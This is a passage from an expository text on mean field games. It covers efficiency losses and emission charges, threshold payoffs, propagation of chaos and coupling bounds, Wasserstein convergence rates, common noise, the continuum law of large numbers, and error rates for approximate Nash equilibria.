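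The bank game from the first section is an exception. A bank's cost depends only on its gap from the average, so a small rise in the average raises costs for banks below it and lowers them for banks above it. Because the gaps sum to zero, these effects cancel, and the limit game's equilibrium is also the planner's solution. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, show that this exception is narrow among games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In one class of these games, each player's cost includes the squared distance between their state and $s$ times the average state, the average does not affect the dynamics, and players don't interact through their controls. If the average state does not start at zero, the equilibrium is efficient only for $s = 0$ or $s = 1$.

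The *price of anarchy* in that paper's title is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the planner's cost. A ratio is an awkward measure for the pollution game. If the lake starts clean, each factory's total payoff is 0 in the mean-field equilibrium and 2.5 under the planner, so there is no meaningful ratio. If it starts dirty, both payoffs fall by the same amount, which changes the ratio even though nobody behaves differently. Cardaliaguet and Rainer use the difference in cost instead, and remark that the ratio "does not seem to make much sense" in their setting. They bound the difference from below, and under a convexity assumption also from above, by powers of the size of the earlier integral along the equilibrium path. The constants depend on the game, so the bounds show what drives the loss but not how large it is in a particular application.

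A charge on emissions can remove the loss. Suppose each factory pays $p$ per unit emitted and the revenue goes back to all factories in equal shares. In the limit, a factory then maximises $a - a^2/2 - pa$ and emits $1 - p$, which is what the planner would choose. The same charge works in the finite game with two or more factories. Each unit a factory emits there does it $p/N$ of damage, but the factory also gets back $p/N$ of the charge on that unit, so the two cancel. This fits Cardaliaguet and Rainer's description of efficient games, in which each player's interaction cost equals the population's average plus the player's marginal effect on that average.

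The planner in these comparisons considers only the players' interests. *Mean Field Models to Regulate Carbon Emissions in Electricity Production* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2021) models producers who choose between fossil fuels and renewables. Without a carbon tax, producers pollute more when they compete than when they cooperate, and stricter regulation narrows the gap. But the producers affect one another only through the electricity price, which falls when average output rises. Competing producers ignore this effect, while the planner takes it into account, as a monopolist would. The planner's objective leaves out consumers, so the "social optimum" need not be good for society.

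### Payoffs that jump

If payoffs jump at a threshold, a change of 1/N in the average can have a large effect on them. Suppose that a project goes ahead when at least half of N players contribute, where N is even and at least 4. Every player gains 10 if the project goes ahead, and each contributor loses 1. Any outcome in which exactly half contribute is then an equilibrium. A contributor who withdrew would gain 1 but lose 10, and a non-contributor who joined would lose 1 and gain nothing.

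This holds for a million players as much as for four. In the limit game, though, a contributor cannot change the share who contribute and does better by keeping the 1, so the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. The finite game also has this equilibrium, but the limit game lacks the one in which players get 9 or 10 instead of 0.

A threshold far from the equilibrium average does not harm the approximation, because one player cannot move the average across it. In this example, though, the players' incentives bring the average exactly to the threshold, because everyone wants the project but prefers that others pay for it.

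The equilibrium with exactly half contributing also requires players to know precisely what the others will do. Uncertainty smooths the jump, but how well depends on the form of the uncertainty. In a majority vote among N voters, with N odd, one vote changes the result only if the others tie. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.5, independently, the probability of a tie is about 2.5% with 1,000 other voters and 0.08% with a million. This probability falls like $1/\sqrt N$, so a voter's expected influence shrinks much more slowly than 1/N. If each votes yes with probability 0.51, the probability of a tie among a million others is about $10^{-90}$. If a voter considers every level of support between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of a tie is exactly 1/N.

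A payoff without jumps can also violate the smoothness assumption if its slope is unbounded. In one of Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's examples, players harvest a shared resource. Each player's payoff is the logarithm of what they take in each period, plus the logarithm of the stock left at the end. With a continuum of players and a loose enough limit on harvests, no single player's restraint affects the stock, so the resource disappears and the payoff is minus infinity.

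With n players, each of weight 1/n, a player who copies this behaviour suffers an infinite loss from ignoring its own effect, however large n is. If all the others take their limit, a player who takes half of its own still saves $1/(2n)$ of the available stock and gets the logarithm of a small positive number, whereas taking its full limit gives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The equilibrium harvests nevertheless approach the limit. In a two-period version with a discount rate of 0.05 and rules that react to the stock, players take 91% of what is available in the last period when n is 10, and 99% when n is 100.

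### Sums instead of averages

Suppose the sum of emissions drives the pollution stock. A factory's emissions then do damage $p$ to itself, however many other factories there are. With the same numbers as before, equilibrium emissions are 0.5 and a factory that ignores its own effect loses 2.5, whatever the value of $N$. Gromova and colleagues' formula has the same feature: a smelter's equilibrium emissions depend on its own fine for pollution but not on the number of smelters. The planner would set each factory's emissions to $1 - 0.5N$, and so would shut them all down if there were two or more.

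Whether a model should use an average or a sum depends on how the number of players, N, grows. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel divides a population of fixed total size into N equal groups, each acting as one player with weight 1/N. An average suits this case, as when an industry of fixed size is split among more, smaller firms. If new factories of the same size keep arriving at the same lake, the model needs a sum.

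The choice is easy to overlook because a model's equations often contain the 1/N from the start. In a price-impact model that Carmona reviews, N traders move a share price by the average of their individual effects. This assumes that the market absorbs any one trader's orders more easily as others join. That may well be true, but it needs evidence, because adding traders to the model does not change how far a real fund pushes the price down when it sells a million shares.

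An application has one value of N, and any sum can be written as N times an average, so the useful check is whether a player's effect on its own payoff through the aggregate is small compared with the direct effects of its action. It can be small even with few players. Gromova and colleagues model three aluminium smelters, in Krasnoyarsk, Bratsk and Irkutsk, using 2016 data on profits, emissions and fines. In their model of poor weather, when the air clears slowly, fines lead the Krasnoyarsk smelter to cut emissions by at most 0.35% from the level that maximises its revenue. If it ignored its effect on the pollution stock, it would lose at most about 0.001% of its revenue. The approximation is excellent because the fines are so low, even though the three smelters interact through a sum.

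## How individual randomness averages out and what common shocks change

The representative agent responds to a population path that it takes as known. In the finite game, that path is random because it depends on every player's shocks. The second premise of the mean-field argument is that these shocks average out as N grows, making the path predictable. This holds under mild conditions when the shocks are individual. Shocks common to all players do not average out, so the limit game must include them.

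### The average of N random paths

Suppose for a moment that the N banks neither borrow nor lend, and that all of them start at a log-reserve of zero. Each reserve then moves only with noise, which has a shared part of weight $\rho$:

$$X^i_t = \sigma\left(\rho W^0_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W^i_t\right) .$$

Averaging leaves the shared part as it is. The individual parts are independent and each has variance $t$, so their mean has variance $t/N$. The standard deviation of the average reserve is therefore

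$$\sigma\sqrt{t\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1-\rho^2}{N}\right)} .$$

With $\sigma = t = 1$ this gives the following values.

| N | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The column for $\rho = 0$ illustrates the *law of large numbers*. As N grows, the average of N independent draws with the same mean and a finite variance approaches that mean, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. This error shrinks much more slowly than a single player's influence, which is of order $1/N$. Among 100 banks, one bank has a weight of 0.01 in the average, but the average typically differs from its mean by 0.10.

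In the column for $\rho = 0.1$, any two banks have a correlation of only $\rho^2 = 0.01$, which an analyst comparing banks in pairs would hardly notice. Yet common noise accounts for half the variance of the average of 100 banks, and for 99% with 10,000 banks.

### Players who react to one another

The calculation above relied on independent individual shocks. In a game, the players' states are not independent even without common noise, because each player reacts to an average that contains everyone's shocks. *Propagation of chaos* is the result that any fixed number of players become independent of one another as N grows. *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* traces the concept to Mark Kac's models of gases. "Chaos" here means independence, and it "propagates" because players who start out independent remain nearly independent later on.

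The standard proof is a *coupling* argument, which compares each player with an imaginary copy. McKean began this line of work in 1967 and Sznitman extended it in 1991, according to *Mean-field stochastic Volterra equations* (2023). Suppose that every player uses the same fixed rule, so that the states move according to

$$dX^i_t = b(X^i_t, \bar X_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t .$$

Changing either argument of $b$ by $x$ changes its value by at most $L|x|$, and the starting states are independent draws from one distribution. Now give player i a copy with the same starting state and the same noise, which responds to the limit average instead of the actual one:

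$$dY^i_t = b(Y^i_t, m(t))\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t , \qquad m(t) = \mathbb{E}[Y^i_t] .$$

The copies are independent of one another, because $m(t)$ is not random. It remains to show that each player stays close to its copy.

1. Subtract the two equations. The noise is the same in both and drops out, so the gap grows only through differences in $b$:
$$|X^i_t - Y^i_t| \le L\int_0^t \Big(|X^i_s - Y^i_s| + |\bar X_s - m(s)|\Big)ds .$$
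2. Split the error in the average into $|\bar X - \bar Y|$ and $|\bar Y - m|$. The first part is at most the average gap between players and copies. The second is the error in an average of N independent draws, so its expected size is at most $s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the largest standard deviation that a copy reaches.
3. Take expectations. By symmetry, all players have the same expected gap $g(t)$, which gives
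$$g(t) \le \frac{Lst}{\sqrt N} + 2L\int_0^t g(s)\,ds .$$
4. Apply *Grönwall's inequality*, which bounds a quantity whose growth is at most proportional to its own size:
$$g(t) \le \frac{Lst}{\sqrt N}\,e^{2Lt} .$$

For any fixed time, the gap between the players and independent copies of the representative agent goes to zero as the number of players N grows. When N is large, a group of two or ten players is therefore almost indistinguishable from the same number of independent copies.

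The exponential makes this bound very loose. Suppose 100 banks all start with zero reserves, and each bank's reserves are pulled towards the average at speed 2, with $\sigma = 1$ and no common noise. At time 1, Grönwall's inequality bounds the expected gap by about 5.5. Because the model is linear, we can solve for the gap exactly. Its expected size is 0.049, less than a hundredth of the bound. The correlation between any two banks' reserves is about 0.03, and with 10,000 banks it is about 0.0003.

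But even the exact gap grows with time. Lending pulls the banks towards one another but not towards any fixed level, so their average drifts with variance $t/N$. By time 100, the average of 100 banks has a standard deviation of 1, twice the spread of the individual banks around it. In the limit game, the average stays at zero. A population large enough for a one-year forecast may therefore be too small for a 100-year one.

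Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games*, prove bounds that hold uniformly in time. The proof requires a pull that brings any two versions of the population together, and an interaction that is weak relative to this pull. The banks fail the first condition because adding the same amount to every reserve doesn't change the gaps between reserves, so the pull doesn't change either.

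Arnese and Lacker's main result concerns how fast the approximation improves as N grows. The coupling argument compares a bank with its own copy in every run of the noise, which is more than most applications need. The approximation is much better if we compare only their probabilities. With 100 banks at time 1, a bank and its copy typically differ by 0.06, but the standard deviation of a bank's reserve is 0.503, against 0.495 in the limit. The average reserve strays upwards as often as downwards, so most of its effect on the probabilities cancels.

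Coupling shows that the squared distance between the joint distribution of $k$ players and that of $k$ independent copies is at most of order $k/N$. Arnese and Lacker improve this to $k^2/N^2$ for interactions that depend smoothly enough on the population's distribution, and no better rate is possible in general. For one player, the distance itself is then of order $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt N$. The error in expected costs can also be of order $1/N$. For example, a bank's expected squared distance from the average at time 1 is 0.243 with 100 banks and 0.245 in the limit.

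All of this takes the players' rule as given. In a Nash equilibrium of the finite game, however, the rule changes with N. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) stress in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* that the coupling argument does not directly cover this case.

### Averages and whole distributions

If players react to the whole empirical distribution, the error in step 2 is the distance between that distribution and its limit, often measured by the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand with total weight 1, the Wasserstein distance is the least work, counted as weight times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other.

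How fast this distance shrinks depends on $d$, the number of variables in each player's state. A bank described by its reserve has $d = 1$, and a firm with an inventory and a unit cost has $d = 2$. For N independent draws, Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that the expected distance is at most a constant times

$$N^{-1/\max(2,d)} ,$$

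with an extra factor of $\log(1+N)$ when $d = 2$. The distribution must not have too many extreme values. Cardaliaguet and colleagues give the same rate for the gap between a player and its copy.

The dimension matters because N points cannot cover a high-dimensional space well. If we divide a cube into N small cubes with sides proportional to $N^{-1/d}$ and scatter N players over them at random, about 37% of the small cubes stay empty. The limit distribution has weight in those cubes, and most of that weight has to travel a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$ to reach the nearest player. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many players when $d = 1$ but a million times as many when $d = 6$.

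For $d = 2$, the error for players spread uniformly over a square is of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, slightly smaller than the general bound. Fournier and Guillin leave open whether the bound can be lowered to this level for all distributions.

The average state has a smaller error than the full distribution. Each coordinate of the average has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ whatever $d$ is, because an excess of players in one small cube nearly cancels a shortage in the next. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, equals the largest error in the average of $f(X)$ over all functions $f$ whose slope is at most 1, and the worst $f$ depends on where the players happen to be. A model in which players react to their average state, or to some other fixed average, involves one $f$ chosen in advance, which does not depend on the sample.

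Smooth dependence on the distribution has a similar advantage. Arnese and Lacker show what can go wrong without it, using an example in which each player's drift is the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and its limit. The drift is zero in the limit, but with finitely many players it equals the full sampling error and pushes everyone in the same direction. The slow, dimension-dependent convergence rate then affects even a single player's probabilities.

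Two features of the distribution can matter more than the dimension. If the states are concentrated on two points, the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ for every $d$, since only the share of players at each point can be wrong. If a few players have very large states, both the distribution and its average converge slowly. Suppose the probability of a state larger than $x$ falls like $x^{-1.5}$, as in the tails economists often fit to wealth. The variance is then infinite and the error shrinks only like $N^{-1/3}$, so going from a thousand players to a million cuts it to a tenth, compared with about a thirtieth at the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

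### Consistency when shocks are common

Each player's influence on the average remains negligible under common noise, such as a panic that hits a million banks at once. But the average is now random no matter how large N is, so the consistency condition can no longer equate it with a fixed path.

The remedy is to apply the law of large numbers separately to each history of the common noise. Once we fix that history, the only remaining randomness is individual, and it cancels as before. The coupling argument also carries over, as Cardaliaguet and colleagues note, if the copies share the common noise and respond to the distribution conditional on it. The consistency condition becomes

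$$\mu_t = \text{Law}\left(X^*_t \mid W^0_s,\ s \le t\right) \quad\text{for every } t .$$

In the bank game, this means the average is $m(t) = \mathbb{E}[X^*_t \mid W^0_s,\ s\le t]$. If banks follow linear rules and start at zero, then $m(t) = \sigma\rho W^0_t$. The representative bank knows how the average depends on the common shocks, and it observes past shocks but not future ones.

The conditioning changes what a probability means. Take the banks with a pull of 2 and $\sigma = 1$ again, now with $\rho = 0.5$. At time 1, the representative bank's probability of being below the default level of −0.7 is 14%. Without common noise, this probability would also be the share of banks in default. Here the share depends on the common shock:

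| Common noise $W^0_1$ | Average log-reserve | Share of banks below −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| −2 | −1 | 76% |

The 14% figure is the average of these shares over all common shocks. A modeller who used the unconditional distribution for the population would conclude that 14% of banks are always in default and miss the crises.

Both equations of the mean field game also become random. In the forward equation, a common shock to the banks moves the whole density sideways without changing its shape. The backward equation is harder, because the final cost depends on the entire history of common shocks, while the value at an earlier time may depend only on the shocks so far. Cardaliaguet and colleagues handle this with a third unknown, which records how the value responds to each new common shock. The cost in computation is large. Even if the common shock were just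 a coin toss every quarter, there would be about a trillion possible histories over ten years. (In macroeconomics, common noise goes by the name of "aggregate shocks".)

Lacker also uses a weaker requirement, which conditions on the past of $\mu$ as well as on the common noise $W^0$. The population's path may then contain randomness that $W^0$ does not determine. One reason to allow this is that solutions meeting the stricter requirement are hard to obtain.

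### A continuum of independent shocks

Economists often skip the limit and start with Aumann's continuum, the interval from 0 to 1. If each agent $i$ tosses a fair coin and $X_i$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it seems obvious that exactly half the population gets heads:

$$\int_0^1 X_i\,di = \tfrac12 .$$

According to *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables* (Hammond, 2023), hundreds of macroeconomics papers appear to rely on some version of this claim. But the integral may not exist. An ordinary integral requires a *measurable* function, which here means that the set of agents with heads must have a well-defined length. Independent tosses give no reason to expect this, since one agent's result carries no information about its neighbors' results.

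Suppose each player in a continuum independently flips a fair coin. Judd (1985) showed in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables* (IID means independent and identically distributed) that, in the usual probability space for independent draws, the event that the set of players with heads has a length is not measurable. The probability that the population has an average is therefore undefined, and so is the probability that this average is one half.

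Enlarging the probability space can make the average exist and equal one half with certainty, but this amounts to assuming the conclusion. Sun and Zhang (2008) point out in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty* that similar constructions can make almost every outcome agree with any function of $i$ chosen in advance.

The enlarged space also fails for subgroups. *A law of large numbers for large economies* (Uhlig, 1996) gives a short proof that if the law of large numbers holds on every interval of agents at once, no randomness is left. For almost every agent $i$, the average of a measurable function over shrinking intervals around $i$ approaches $X_i$. If all these averages are one half, then $X_i$ must be one half, but a coin toss coded as 0 or 1 never gives that value. *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty* (Feldman and Gilles,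 1985) had already shown that a countable family of groups is enough to cause the failure. Economists therefore cannot use the ordinary interval to make risks cancel in every region or age group.

A related difficulty arises if we treat the shocks as one function of both the agent and the outcome. Hammond and Sun, in *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property*, show that if this function is measurable in the usual sense, almost every agent's shock must be independent of itself. The probability $p$ of an event that is independent of itself satisfies $p = p^2$, so $p$ is 0 or 1 and the shock is constant.

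*The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension* (Sun, 2006) provides the best-known repair. By Fubini's theorem, averaging over agents and then outcomes gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order. A *Fubini extension* keeps this property while adding enough measurable sets to the space of agent–outcome pairs to accommodate independent shocks. In such a space, shocks are independent for almost every pair of agents if and only if they average out, meaning that in every group of positive size, the realised distribution equals the theoretical one with probability 1.

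The ordinary interval still cannot serve as the set of agents, but Sun and Zhang show that an extension of it can. The extension has the same points but assigns a length to more sets. *A Mean Field Competition* (2017) uses the exact law in a mean field game, and *A Mean Field Game of Sequential Testing* (2024) uses a conditional version, the continuum counterpart of conditioning on common noise. *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics* instead gives up the rule that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up.

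Taking limits of finite games avoids the problem. The average over N players is a finite sum, so it always exists. Letting N grow requires at most a sequence of independent shocks, which exists by standard probability theory. The consistency condition in the limit game involves only the representative agent's distribution, so it requires no integral over agents. The coupling argument also gives the size of the error at each N, which an exact law of large numbers for a continuum cannot do. Uhlig similarly defines the integral over agents as the mean-square limit of averages over finitely many agents.

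Working with distributions helps even when nothing is random. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) gives an example in which each of $2k$ players has a number $x$, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the actions $x$ and $-x$ are equally good and better than all others. It is an equilibrium for neighbouring players to alternate between the two, and as $k$ grows the actions spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1. No equilibrium on the ordinary continuum has this spread, because half the agents in every small interval would have to choose $x$ and half $-x$, which is impossible for the same reason as with the coin tosses. The distribution of numbers and actions still has a limit, which puts equal weight on $x$ and $-x$ for each $x$.

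Even when the law of large numbers holds, the limit game may not resemble the finite one. Uhlig describes an insurance contract for agents who privately observe their own incomes, while the average income is public. Each agent reports an income and receives or pays the difference from the average, but everyone pays a heavy penalty if the average report does not match the public figure. With finitely many agents, a single false report triggers the penalty, so reporting honestly is a best response when everyone else does. In a continuum, no single report moves the average, so every agent gains by claiming to be poor. The two games differ because the penalty jumps as soon as the average report departs from the public figure, much as the payoff jumped in the contribution game.

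## Using the limit solution in the finite game: approximate Nash equilibria

A mean-field equilibrium gives each player a strategy that is optimal against a fixed population path. In the finite game, the path varies with random shocks to individual players, and each player's actions also shift it slightly. The mean-field strategies are therefore usually not an exact Nash equilibrium of the finite game. But both effects shrink as the number of players N grows, so a player should gain little by deviating while everyone else keeps to the mean-field strategy.

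Strategies form an *approximate Nash equilibrium* with error ε if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With ε = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace the explicit definition to Radner, who wanted to model oligopolies in which exact best responses may be unrealistic.

The central theorem goes back to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. If all N players use the representative agent's strategy, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error $\varepsilon_N$ that tends to zero as N grows. Djete and Touzi also credit the three with the convergence rate, $N^{-1/2}$.

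### The proof in four steps

Take N players whose states follow

$$dX^i_t = b(X^i_t, \bar X_t, \alpha^i_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t$$

and who minimise the expected cost

$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T f(X^i_t,\bar X_t,\alpha^i_t)\,dt + g(X^i_T,\bar X_T)\right] .$$

Let $m(t)$ be the equilibrium path of the average and $\alpha^*(t,x)$ the representative agent's rule. Starting states are independent draws with finite variance, and controls stay within fixed bounds. The functions $b$, $f$ and $g$ are *Lipschitz*, meaning that changing an argument changes their value by at most a constant $L$ times the size of the change. The speed of a player who follows the rule is also Lipschitz. Below, $C$ stands for constants that do not depend on $N$.

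1. The population stays close to its limit path. If everyone uses the rule, the coupling argument from the previous section gives
$$\mathbb{E}|\bar X_t - m(t)| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N} .$$
This step uses the Lipschitz dynamics, the finite variance, and the consistency condition, which makes $m(t)$ the mean of the independent copies.
2. A deviator moves the population by order 1/N. Suppose player 1 switches to another control $\beta$ while the noise and everyone else's rule stay the same. Because controls are bounded, player 1's own state changes by at most some constant $R$ on average. Let $D(t)$ be the expected change in each other player's state. The average then changes by at most $D(t) + R/N$, and the Lipschitz dynamics give
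$$D(t) \le L\int_0^t\Big(2D(s) + \frac{R}{N}\Big)ds , \qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t) \le \frac{LRt}{N}\,e^{2Lt} .$$
The exponential allows for the other players' reactions, which can magnify the deviation, but by a factor that doesn't grow with N.
3. The deviator's cost is close to its cost against the fixed path. Let $J(\beta; m)$ be the cost of the control $\beta$ if the average follows $m(t)$ exactly. By the first two steps, the actual average stays within $C/\sqrt N$ of $m(t)$ even after the deviation. Lipschitz dynamics keep the deviator's state equally close to the state it would have against $m(t)$, and Lipschitz costs turn this into
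$$|J^1(\beta) - J(\beta;m)| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N} .$$
The same $C$ works for every deviation because the controls are bounded.
4. Against the fixed path, the rule was already optimal, so $J(\alpha^*;m) \le J(\beta;m)$. Applying step 3 once to $\beta$ and once to $\alpha^*$ gives
$$J^1(\beta) \ge J(\beta;m) - \frac{C}{\sqrt N} \ge J(\alpha^*;m) - \frac{C}{\sqrt N} \ge J^1(\alpha^*) - \frac{2C}{\sqrt N} .$$

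The deviator therefore saves at most $\varepsilon_N = 2C/\sqrt N$. If the costs are continuous but not Lipschitz, the third step can still give a vanishing error, but no rate.

A deviator in the finite game may observe the other players' states, which the representative agent does not do. This gives it no advantage in step 4, because the others' individual shocks carry no information about its own future shocks. Against a fixed path, a control that depends on those shocks is therefore just a randomised control, which cannot beat the optimum.

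The argument also works with common noise if $m(t)$ is the average conditional on the common shocks. Campi and Wu (2026), in *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development*, apply it to electricity producers who choose how fast to add or remove capacity. The electricity price falls as average capacity rises, and regional weather affects all producers at once. Campi and Wu obtain an error of order $N^{-1/2}$.

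Their controls have no fixed bound, however, and the constant in their estimate grows with the size of the deviation. To get one ε for all deviations, we also have to rule out very large ones. The price has a cap, so revenue grows at most in proportion to the capacity a producer adds, while adjustment costs grow with the square of the rate of change. Deviations beyond some size that doesn't depend on N therefore lose money whatever the other producers do.

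### What determines the rate

The $N^{-1/2}$ term comes from random fluctuations in the average; the deviator's own influence on the average is only of order $1/N$. How much a player can gain from the fluctuations depends on what it observes and how its payoff responds to a small mistake.

We can compute the gain exactly in the one-shot game, where a player's best action was $b + \lambda m$. Let player $i$ have its own constant $b_i = b + z_i$, where the $z_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its loss is half the squared distance between its action and $b_i + \lambda\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the average action. In the mean-field equilibrium, player $i$ chooses $b_i + \lambda m$, with $m = b/(1-\lambda)$. With $N$ players, $\bar a = m + \bar z$, so each player misses its target by $\lambda\bar z$ and has an expected loss of $\lambda^2/(2N)$.

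A player who sees everyone's draws before acting can hit the target exactly and gains $\lambda^2/2N$. A player who sees only its own draw can correct only for its own contribution to $\bar z$, so it gains $\lambda^2/2N^2$. If the loss is the distance itself rather than half its square, small mistakes add much more to the loss, and a player who sees all the draws gains $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}|\bar z|$, or about $0.8\lambda/\sqrt N$ if the draws are normal. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gains are as follows.

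| Loss | What the deviator sees | Gain, N = 100 | Gain, N = 10,000 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | its own draw | 0.0000125 | 0.00000000125 | $1/N^2$ |
| Half the squared distance | all draws | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 | $1/N$ |
| Distance | all draws | 0.04 | 0.004 | $1/\sqrt N$ |

The standard rate is thus the best possible if we assume only that payoffs are Lipschitz and let players observe one another. Payoffs that are smooth and flat at their maximum often give a faster rate.

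The rate can also be slower than $N^{-1/2}$. If players respond to the whole empirical distribution, step 1 has to bound the distance between that distribution and its limit, which shrinks slowly as N grows when each player's state has many variables. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games to their Mean Field* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out the resulting rates for games in which a leader, such as a regulator, moves first and N followers respond with delays. Its ε bounds both a follower's gain from deviating and the leader's.

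Let $d$ be the number of variables in a follower's state. If the delays have a discrete distribution, the error is of order $N^{-1/d}$ for $d > 4$ and $N^{-1/4}$ for $d < 4$. The second rate is slower than $N^{-1/2}$ even for $d = 1$ because the proof uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. If players form two separate clusters, the fraction in each typically differs from its value in the limit distribution by about $1/\sqrt N$. The average squared distance is then of order $N^{-1/2}$, and its square root is of order $N^{-1/4}$.

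In the most general case, the rate also depends on the highest power $q$ for which the moment $\mathbb{E}|X_0|^q$ of the starting states is finite. With $d = 6$ and $q = 5$, the bound is of order $N^{-1/11}$, so cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred billion times as many players.

These are upper bounds, and they can be tightened for games with certain structure. Bensoussan and colleagues recover $N^{-1/2}$ for every $d$ if the distribution enters the dynamics and costs only through population averages of fixed functions, since the sampling error in such averages is of order $N^{-1/2}$ whatever $d$ is. Because of the delays, they also require these averages to be separable from the other variables.

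### Trading before an index changes

The fastest rate among these dynamic games comes from a model of stock trading. When a stock joins a major index, the funds that track the index have to buy it, usually at the close of a known trading day. Other traders try to buy before the announcement and sell to the funds later. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) models n such traders, who disagree about which stocks will join. Each trader's orders temporarily change the price the others pay.

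Let $\bar\pi_n$ be the traders' average belief, a list of probabilities for the possible new indices, and let $\bar\pi$ be its counterpart in the limit. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that a trader who deviates from the mean-field schedule gains at most

$$C\delta_n^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta_n = \frac1n + \|\bar\pi_n - \bar\pi\| .$$

If the average belief approaches its limit at the rate 1/n, the error is therefore of order $1/n^2$.

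One reason for the fast rate is that the traders have no individual noise. Their inventories change only when they trade, and the announcement that resolves their uncertainty is common to all. The average therefore differs from its limit path by order $\delta_n$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$. The other reason is that trading costs are quadratic, so a trader's possible gain is of order $\delta_n^2$ rather than $\delta_n$, as in the pollution game.

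The result assumes that traders start with no inventory, that their past trades have no remaining effect on prices, and that a trader never profits on balance from its own price impact, which rules out price manipulation. The schedules may not be approximately optimal after every history, such as one in which someone has already made a large mistake.

The condition on beliefs matters most for the rate. Suppose each trader independently assigns a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6 to a stock joining, with equal chance. The average belief of 10,000 traders then typically differs from 0.5 by 0.001, which is ten times $1/n$. With independent draws like these, $\delta_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the error is of order $1/n$.

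The traders' total size also has to stay fixed as n grows, so each trader becomes smaller. This may not describe the real market well. Fiechtner and Blanchet cite a Bloomberg report that two index-rebalancing teams at Millennium, a hedge fund, earned about $3.7 billion in June 2026. Their simulations instead add traders of a fixed size to the same market, so a trader's price impact doesn't shrink as n grows.

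### Players who start far from the rest

The usual theorem bounds a player's expected gain, averaged over its possible starting states. If the average gain is ε, a player could still gain 1,000ε from a starting state with probability 0.001. Djete and Touzi rule this out for most starting states. They show that the largest gain over all players and all starting points within distance $N^\delta$ of the origin tends to zero, though they give no rate.

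How fast this radius may grow depends on how strongly the dynamics respond to extreme players. If they respond to the average state, any $\delta < 1$ works, because a player who starts at a distance $x$ contributes only about $x/N$ to the average. This contribution vanishes if $x$ grows more slowly than $N$, but a player who starts at a distance $N$ shifts the average by about 1, so its effect is not negligible. If the dynamics instead respond to a measure in which one player counts for at most $1/N$, however extreme its state, the result covers all starting points.

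In a large population, usually no player starts in the excluded region. Suppose the starting states have a mean square of 1, and take $\delta = 0.75$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the expected number of players who start outside the radius is at most $N \cdot N^{-1.5} = N^{-0.5}$. With 10,000 players, the radius is 1,000 and the expected number outside it is at most 0.01.

Djete and Touzi also let a player's payoff depend on the whole distribution of its final state, given where it started, not only on an expected value. Their continuous-time result assumes the drift is bounded and players cannot control the size of the noise.

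### What a small ε leaves open

An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one. In the pollution game, suppose each factory on the lake either runs or shuts down, and running earns nothing. Each factory suffers damage of 0.5 times the share of factories that run. In the limit, a single factory does not affect this share, so it is indifferent between running and shutting down, and everyone running is a mean-field equilibrium. In the finite game, running lowers a factory's own payoff by $0.5/N$, so nobody runs in the only equilibrium. With 1,000 factories, everyone running is still an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.0005, but average emissions are 1 instead of 0 and every factory is worse off by 0.5 than in the exact equilibrium.

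The limit game in this example has many equilibria, because every share of running factories is consistent. But even when the equilibrium is unique, a small ε can leave the aggregate far from its equilibrium value. In the one-shot game with half the squared distance as the loss, $b = 0$, $\lambda = 0.99$ and no random draws, the only equilibrium is that everyone chooses 0. If everyone instead chooses 1, each player's target is 0.99, and a player who switches to 0.99 alone gains only 0.00005. Each player is only 0.01 above its target, but the average is 1 above its equilibrium value, because every player's mistake raises the others' targets.

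Random draws add a further error to the average action. In the earlier game with such draws, when N is 100, a player who sees only its own draw can gain at most 0.0000125 by deviating, but the average action typically differs from its limit by 0.1. The trading game shows a similar difference even without individual noise. If beliefs converge at the rate 1/n, a trader's gain from deviating is of order $1/n^2$, but the finite game's equilibrium inventories and prices are only guaranteed to be within order 1/n of their limits. The second bound is the one needed to predict prices.

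### Players who leave the game at a boundary

Sometimes ε doesn't vanish. Campi and Fischer (2016), in *N-player games and mean field games with absorption*, study games in which a player leaves for good when its state reaches a boundary, as a bank does when it defaults. They give a counterexample with Lipschitz dynamics and continuous cost functions, but no noise after the start.

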